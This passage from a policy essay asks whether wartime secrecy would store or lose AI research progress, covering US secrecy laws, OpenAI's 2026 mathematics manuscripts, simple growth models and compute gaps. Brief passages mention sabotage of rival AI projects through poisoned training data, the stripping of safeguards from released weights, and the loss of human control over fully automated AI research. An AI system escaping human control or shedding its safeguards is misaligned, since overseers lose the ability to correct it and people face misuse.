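| Classification by executive order | Only if the government owns, commissioned or controls the information | No. It ends on a date or event that an official chooses, normally within 25 years | The official who classified the information, or a successor or superior |
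| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent | A wartime order lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and agencies can then renew it | The Commissioner of Patents, once the agencies that wanted the order agree |
| Export controls | Yes, except for published research and research meant for publication | No | The Commerce Department |
| Government contracts | Only for work under the contract | Only if the contract provides for it | The agency that signed the contract |
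| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Yes, but it gives no general power to order secrecy | No. Most of it expires on dates that Congress sets and has often extended | The president, or Congress by letting it expire |

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. According to its text on GovInfo, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. A training method that Google developed with its own money does not qualify. An agency would first have to buy the research, commission it or take control of it in some other way.

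The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly connected to national security. That would protect some university work, but in a war officials could argue that most advanced AI research had such a connection. They could set classification to expire when the war ends, but nothing requires them to. A president can also replace the order without asking Congress.

The Invention Secrecy Act, like the wartime programme of secrecy orders before it, applies to private inventors. Inventors can seek compensation for their losses. The act's one-year limit on orders applies only in peacetime. During a national emergency, orders stay in force until six months after the president or Congress ends the emergency, which may be long after the war. President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in December 1950, and it kept its legal effect until September 1978,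 25 years after the armistice.

For AI, the act's main weakness is that it covers only inventions in patent applications. A patent eventually makes the invention public, so a company that wants to hide a training method has a good reason not to apply for one, and without an application the Patent Office cannot issue a secrecy order.

Export controls cover more of what the companies keep to themselves. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed technology abroad. It also treats sharing that technology with a foreign citizen in the United States as an export, unless the person has permanent residence or refugee status. A laboratory with many foreign researchers might need licences for conversations between its own staff. The British physicists at the Rad Lab were authorized to share the work, but strict export controls could leave some of an AI laboratory's employees without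 that authorization.

Published technology is exempt, and so is research that scientists normally publish, provided they have not agreed to restrictions on it. Universities can therefore send papers on training methods to any country. But if the department put such methods on its list, a company that had kept one secret would need a licence to send it abroad. Companies that keep their research secret therefore give the government more control over it.

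In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Published weights were exempt. In May the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

To stop Americans from publishing, the department would have to narrow the exemption and then defend the change in court. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That ruling would help someone who wanted to publish a program, but it might help less with weights, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. Judges might also defer more to the government in wartime.

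A contract is much simpler, because a company that wants the money accepts the conditions, which can include classification and a duty to get approval before publishing. OSRD worked mostly this way. But the government paid for nearly all of the Rad Lab's work, whereas frontier laboratories rely mainly on investors and customers. A contract for one military project would not restrict the rest of a company's research.

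The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders ahead of others. In principle, he could direct chips or data-centre time to military projects. Open research might then slow for lack of computing, even though anyone could still publish. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required companies to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

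A sixth law, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts data on nuclear weapons no matter who produces the data, so it could apply to an AI system's calculations about bomb design but not to AI research in general.

### From voluntary sharing to a government programme

None of these powers would let a president simply declare a private laboratory's research secret, as Congress did for nuclear research in 1946. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, or a president could get much of the same effect by making the leading companies government contractors. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If the government paid for that research, it could classify it under the existing order.

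Policy in 2026 was far from this kind of closure. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made it policy to work with private companies. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says developers are asked to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

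The order did bring some secrecy by requiring several departments to develop a classified process for testing how well advanced models can carry out or resist computer attacks. The government would own the test results, so it could keep them secret even though a private company had built the model. The company might then know less than the government about what its own model could do.

China's government has broader powers over private companies. Its State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and normally keeps secrets for up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level of secrecy, though officials can extend these limits. Separate rules let the authorities keep patent applications secret and restrict exports of listed technologies, including some algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work.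 None of these restrictions ends automatically when a war does. But the government does not always use its powers to close research, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of some of their best models.

### Who would hold the records

The government could publish the Rad Lab's work because it had paid for it. A frontier AI laboratory's records are mostly code, weights, training logs and messages between employees, stored on computers that the company owns or rents. If the company had paid for the work, it could keep those records secret after a war or delete many of them.

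A government that wanted to publish such records might have to pay for them. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be private property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses one. Similarly, under federal contracts the government usually gets broad rights to technical data it has paid for, but only limited rights to data that a contractor developed at its own expense. If a company used both government money and its own to develop a model, lawyers could argue for a long time over who may release what.

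The European Union's AI Act requires something closer to OSRD's reports. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and give regulators that documentation on request. The regulators must protect trade secrets, though, so the documents would not reach outside researchers. The documents also describe the finished model. A researcher trying to improve on it might learn more from the logs of failed runs, which companies have little reason to organize for anyone else.

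### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a small peacetime example of a company holding back results and then releasing them. In May 2026 it published a disproof, found by an unreleased model, of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results on long-standing open problems. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

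Later that month, OpenAI said an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not say which problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the model producing more and more proofs in private while mathematicians publicly debated the future of their field.

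On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results for anyone to download, under the heading "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, under an open-source licence.

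OpenAI also released general estimates of the computing used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful paid service. OpenAI released shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The company did not release the model or disclose its name. It also withheld the prompts it had given the model and the computing time for each problem. An advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped set up in September, had asked AI companies to disclose both.

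News reports disagree about whether this group vouched for the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times says it had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because a panel formed in September could hardly have checked 722 manuscripts by 6 October.

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, since a reader can test a proof without access to the person or system that found it. OpenAI had also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. By late November about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

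The public release soon exposed mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Three out of 722 is a small share, but neither a computer nor a careful human reader had checked most of the rest.

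Human checking was slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven of them notable, and only one had a formal check in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians also disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

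Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it matches the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the two for the Navier-Stokes problem and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thought the Lean code contained a real solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who trusted the computer check could therefore have studied an argument in the paper that no computer had verified.

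Outsiders could test very little of what OpenAI claimed about the model. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could repeat the results. He also wanted the company to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. The model's success rate cannot be calculated from the 372 groups and 4,000 problems, because a group is not the same as a problem and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

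The release also contained almost no AI research. Mathematicians got proofs they could use, but nobody outside OpenAI learned how to train a model that could find them. This was like a radar laboratory publishing its measurements of water vapour but keeping its magnetron secret.

OpenAI kept its next major proof secret. On 26 October it claimed to have solved part of another prize problem by proving that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it.

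## Would closed AI research be stored and released?

OpenAI can publish its Yang-Mills proof as soon as its committee of physicists is satisfied. A government that had closed AI research for a war would face a harder choice, because an enemy could read whatever the government released. The research would also include methods and models that other people could use to build more AI.

Whether AI would keep advancing inside the closed programme is a separate question from whether outsiders would later get the results. People who ask whether a war would delay transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, are mostly asking about the programme itself. The best researchers and most of the chips would probably be there, so the date when someone first built such a system would depend on how fast the insiders worked. Microwave radar was likewise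 in use on Allied bombers years before the public could read how it worked. Release would determine who else could build on the programme's results, and when.

Release could also affect when transformative AI was first built, if the war ended before then. If the programme then shut down, as the Rad Lab did, whoever continued the work would have to start from the research it had released.

### A simple calculation

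Suppose that open research normally advances by 1 unit a year. During a war it advances by o units a year, while closed research advances by c. Later, outsiders can use a share f of the closed results. For each year of war they eventually have o + fc units of progress, where peace would have given them 1. They end up ahead only if

o + fc > 1

Until the release they have only o, so they are behind for the whole war and for however long clearance takes afterwards.

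The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. Radar's c is Rabi's estimate of four times the normal pace, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Case | Length of war | o | c | f | o + fc | Outsiders' final position, in years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 5 years | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 ahead |
| Basic physics | 5 years | 0.2 | 0 | any | 0.2 | 4 behind |
| AI, favourable | 3 years | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 ahead |
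| AI, unfavourable | 3 years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | about 2 behind |

Hardly anyone outside the authorized group worked on microwave radar, so outsiders depended entirely on the release. If Rabi was right, they gained as long as they could use more than a quarter of the results. The Series probably met that standard, even though its editors left out much of the work on components. Many of the physicists who built radar had set aside basic physics to do so, and no release could have made up for that.

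For AI, the 1 unit is what outsiders would have received in peacetime through papers, downloadable models and people changing jobs. Frontier laboratories already publish little, so a war would take away less than it would have ten years ago. The value of o also depends on which countries are fighting. A war that closed research in both the United States and China would cut neutral countries off from their best sources of free models.

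In the favourable case, outsiders are a year and a half behind when the war ends, but a year and a half ahead once they have absorbed the release. In the unfavourable case, the release barely helps them.

The date of transformative AI depends on different numbers. Suppose it is four units away when a long war begins. With c = 2, the insiders reach it in two years instead of four, even if outsiders see none of their results. In the unfavourable case, the insiders advance by at most 0.8 units a year, even if they use everything that outsiders publish, so they need at least five years.

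The table overstates the gain from release because it counts every released result as new to outsiders. If half of what outsiders found for themselves in the favourable case was also in the release, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Rediscovery after the war reduces the gain further. By the time engineers could easily get North's wartime report on matched filters, its central result had been public for seventeen years.

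### The case that progress would be stored

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AI programme. He wrote in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He thought the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He also expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

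Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses to follow once the danger had passed and the world had stabilized. He gave radar, satellites and nuclear power as precedents. He pointed out that Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

The 707 is a weaker precedent than radar because Boeing reused what its own engineers knew, and passengers benefited from the jet without gaining that knowledge. A company could likewise sell AI services after a war and keep all its methods secret, which would benefit customers but leave other researchers unable to build on the work. Radar supports the stronger claim that outsiders can get the knowledge as well as the products, but somebody had to arrange and pay for its release.

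Aschenbrenner's case is stronger on the speed of research inside the programme. A government at war could pay for more chips than investors would and put the best researchers from rival companies in one place. The atomic programmes of the Second World War show how much government backing can matter. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the American and German programmes had spent nearly the same amount and reached similar results by the winter of 1941–1942. Roosevelt then gave the bomb top priority, while German officials kept their project at laboratory scale and never achieved a chain reaction.

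Secrecy would slow the insiders somewhat. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner used a hypothetical 10 percent slowdown to argue that the country would be better off with research at 90 percent speed than with research that China could steal at once. That figure is compatible with Gross's finding that secrecy orders did no clear harm to OSRD's contractors, but Aschenbrenner had in mind much tighter security than the Rad Lab's. Researchers would work in sealed rooms, know only their own part of the project and need several people's approval to run any code. A war would probably impose such rules suddenly, which he warned would slow research far more than introducing them gradually.

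The radar case suggests two more reasons to expect stored progress, though these are inferences and not part of Aschenbrenner's argument. First, AI researchers' code, weights and training logs are already files, and code runs the same way for other people as for its author, whereas a reader of *Microwave Magnetrons* still had to learn how to make a magnetron. Second, an AI system could sort and summarize disorganized records like those that overwhelmed the Publication Board.

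The other reason is that the staff would eventually leave. Much of what physics gained from radar came through people like Purcell and Townes, who took their skills to universities. AI researchers would do the same if the programme broke up, and they would know which methods had failed as well as which had worked. But they could use that knowledge freely only if the government lifted their secrecy obligations, and most of them might never leave if the programme became permanent.

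### The case that it would not

A war could also slow the closed programme itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI because China would not wait for it to succeed. They expected rival states to disable any project that threatened to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence.

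A rival could begin by spying on the researchers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the computers that run the cooling and power systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that a government could protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and leave less money for chips. They compared the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and thought it might postpone superintelligence.

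A precedent on a much smaller scale is Japan's main atomic project, which ended after an air raid destroyed the building that housed it in April 1945. The raid hardly changed the outcome, because the shortage of people and materials had already done the project more damage than the bombs did. The project had fewer than fifteen full-time staff, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and had failed to separate the uranium it needed.

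AI researchers could run short of chips even if they were never bombed, because Taiwan is central to making AI chips and commanders might want the existing ones for other work. How much this would slow research depends on how much recent progress has come from better methods, which could keep improving with a fixed stock of chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of AI capability. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed the same. That is a little over half the normal pace, so the unfavourable case uses c = 0.5. The real figure could be lower, because researchers also need chips to test new methods.

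The programme might also lose people. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding them would send some of them abroad. The Rad Lab avoided much of this problem by including its British allies, but it had few scientists from the countries it was fighting.

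Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether a single project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, faster than several projects would. Pooling all Western computing would by itself speed up development, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent teams could reduce innovation. China might also respond by combining its own projects or trying to slow the American one. Forethought found it unclear which effects would be larger. The history of radar doesn't settle the question either, because the Rad Lab had central funding but also borrowed from many other laboratories.

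Even if the insiders made rapid progress, the conditions for releasing their work might not be met. This is an inference, since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about preventing disaster, not about what a government would publish afterwards. Stewart's committee wanted to withhold research only until the enemy could no longer use it, but a standoff between two nuclear powers might never reach that point. Officials who applied the committee's test honestly might then keep the results secret for decades.

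Hendrycks and colleagues hoped the standoff would end sooner, as states accepted inspections in return for safety from sabotage. They suggested that AI inspectors could check a rival's data centre and report only whether it was following the rules. These inspections would reduce the danger of war but would be designed to reveal as little research as possible, so two countries could make peace without either publishing its work.

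Private ownership would be another obstacle to release. The government might owe the companies compensation, and they would have reason to object because they would still be competing with each other after the war.

### Critics who doubt that so much would close

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics think the government would have little need to close AI research. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that a general-purpose model is of limited use to an intelligence agency without secret information about the agency's own work. The agency already knows how to protect such information, so it could use the same model as everyone else and classify only how it used that model.

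In the calculation, o would stay close to 1 and there would be little to store. Radar after 1945 worked roughly this way, with general methods public and military details secret. The argument is much weaker for a model that can find flaws in software or design a pathogen without any secret information, because the government might want to restrict the model itself and not just the government's own uses of it.

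A critic in Lawfare argues that trying to lock up knowledge of AGI would probably fail and would hold back American progress. The critic would prefer a large public effort like the Apollo programme, which was much more open than the Manhattan Project. AI methods have spread rapidly around the world since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But companies were publishing most of their methods during that time, so the spread is weak evidence about what would happen once companies stopped publishing and a government guarded the rest.

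Aschenbrenner agreed that security at the laboratories was poor. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a short conversation was enough for an employee to give away the main idea behind an advance. But he thought the secrets could be protected, because only a few dozen people at a given laboratory needed to know the details of any one advance. If he was wrong about that, o would be higher than the government intended, and the harm to outsiders would be smaller.

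### How fast AI methods lose value

A textbook on microwave magnetrons was still useful seven years after the research. AI research may go out of date sooner because its methods improve quickly. Researchers usually measure this improvement by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing a given level of performance requires.

Ho and colleagues modelled a system's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

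where F is the computing used in training, k is how much extra computing helps and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. This gave k = 0.168. Among the best models, Δb was 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

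Other recent reports use a lower rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the same rate to project a total gain of about 27 times by the end of 2026. Ho and colleagues got a higher rate, about 9 times a year, when they looked at the models with the best methods for their time rather than the most capable ones.

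The table shows how much more computing someone with old methods would need to match someone with the newest ones.

| Yearly improvement | 1 year behind | 3 years behind | 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6 times | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 9 times | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |

The figures for five years are hard to take literally because the underlying estimates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 50 times a year around their central figure of 6. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only three families of models. Two families implied a rate of 4 or 5 times a year, and the third implied about 20, a result they distrusted. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they had too little data to test.

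Even progress as fast as 3 times a year would not necessarily make secret AI research worthless by the end of a war, because the table only compares old methods with newer ones. The old methods still work as well as they did, and they become cheaper to use as chips improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, so after three years the same money buys about 3.4 times as much computing.

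The loss therefore depends on whether outsiders have found something better in the meantime. If open research stalled during the war, the closed results would be as useful to outsiders when released as they would have been earlier. This is roughly what happened with radar. If a neutral country had kept publishing and had caught up, the release would contain little new. In both cases, outsiders would have gone without the closed results during the war, and a later release could not undo that delay.

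A government could also release only results that were several years old, to keep its own programme ahead. If it held results back for three years, and the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, outsiders would always need 27 times as much computing as insiders to match them. At a factor of 6 a year, they would need 216 times as much. Releasing everything at once would be far more valuable to outsiders than a steady supply of old results.

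If one unit in the first calculation is a year of improvement in methods, these rates can be used to convert units roughly into amounts of computing. In the favourable case, outsiders finish 1.5 units ahead. At the slower rate of 3 times a year, they would need about a fifth of the computing they would have needed without the war, and at the faster rate of 6, about a fifteenth. In the unfavourable case, they would need about 8 times as much at the slower rate and 33 times as much at the faster one.

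### What outsiders could do without the chips

Like the physicists who bought surplus radar parts after 1945, AI researchers would need equipment as well as documents. A more efficient training method helps anyone who trains a model, even a small one, but model weights are useful only to people with enough hardware to run them.

Suppose a university has one-hundredth of the computing that a frontier laboratory had before the war, and the government releases methods that are 27 times more efficient. The university could then train a model that previously required more than a quarter of the laboratory's computing. But the laboratory would have the same methods, so it would keep its hundredfold advantage.

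The gap could also grow during the war. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in AI hardware has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while better chips add a factor of 1.5 and better methods a conservative factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 11 a year. Outsiders who missed all three gains for three years would be about 1,400 times behind. Publishing the methods would remove a factor of 27, but outsiders would still be about 53 times behind because they had fewer and older chips.

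Those rates come from peacetime, and an economy at war might not sustain them. But the example shows why releasing documents could help AI less than it helped radar. The postwar physicists could do important work with a single klystron, whereas some AI methods may show their value only in very large training runs. A government could help by selling or lending its data centres after the war. If computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a three-year-old chip would still give about 30 percent as much computing as a new chip that cost the same. If the chips had been destroyed, or the government still wanted them for defence, outsiders would have to wait for new ones.

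### Radar or the bomb

AI has some of the features that helped get radar research released and some that kept bomb research secret. Companies, hospitals and universities would want the results, as airlines and television companies wanted microwave equipment. But a model that helps one user write software might also help another attack a power station.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that such technology should spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it gives attackers the means to cause a catastrophe. They thought AI often helps attackers more, because developing a cure takes longer than spreading a new virus, and power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws. They recognized that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser, is easier to defend. Supporters of open release argue that AI mainly helps defenders. If they are right, AI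 resembles radar more than the bomb, and a government would have less reason to withhold it.

A government might release methods but withhold weights. The panel that cleared the Series could strike out one doubtful topic and let the rest of a book appear. A government could not reliably remove a dangerous capability from weights in the same way, because someone who has them can remove the safeguards and train the model further for harmful work. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They considered such a release worse than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists could then use the model too.

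This weakens an argument that had helped get radar research released. In 1945 there was little point in withholding what the Germans had already copied. With AI, a government might know that its main rival had stolen a model and still refuse to publish it, to keep it from everyone else.

Methods would have a better chance of release than weights. General Groves's test was whether a small group could quickly rediscover the work. Many AI ideas would pass, because someone can think of them and try them on a small model. A method that works only on tens of thousands of chips would fail, as the factory processes for making bomb material did. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to protect research ideas as well as weights, but they did not propose banning the release of every model or method. The government might plausibly publish general methods and keep the most capable weights secret, which would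 make f much lower for large results than for small ones.

### If AI does the research

All these numbers would change if AI systems took over AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better training methods come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of a system that could do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster, rather than a million times, ten years of progress would fit into one.

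With c = 10, work that would normally take four years would take less than five months. A war that closed AI research could then bring transformative AI sooner, provided the programme kept its chips. Outsiders could also progress faster than normal even if few of the closed results were released. If open research continued at o = 0.3, they would need only 7 percent of those results to match normal progress.

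But f would probably fall as c rose. Ten years of progress would contain more dangerous capabilities than one year, and the most valuable result would be the AI researcher itself. Aschenbrenner most feared that China would steal the weights of such a system and use them to catch up at once. A government that shared this fear would guard those weights more closely than anything else it had. Hendrycks and colleagues thought people would very likely lose control of fully automated research if they ran it at full speed. If that happened, no official could decide what to publish.

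Outsiders might also struggle to absorb what they received, as mathematicians did with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Ten years of AI research would take much longer to understand than those manuscripts, and outsiders would need a lot of computing power to test it. AI could help them read it, but only if they already had a capable model and the chips to run it.
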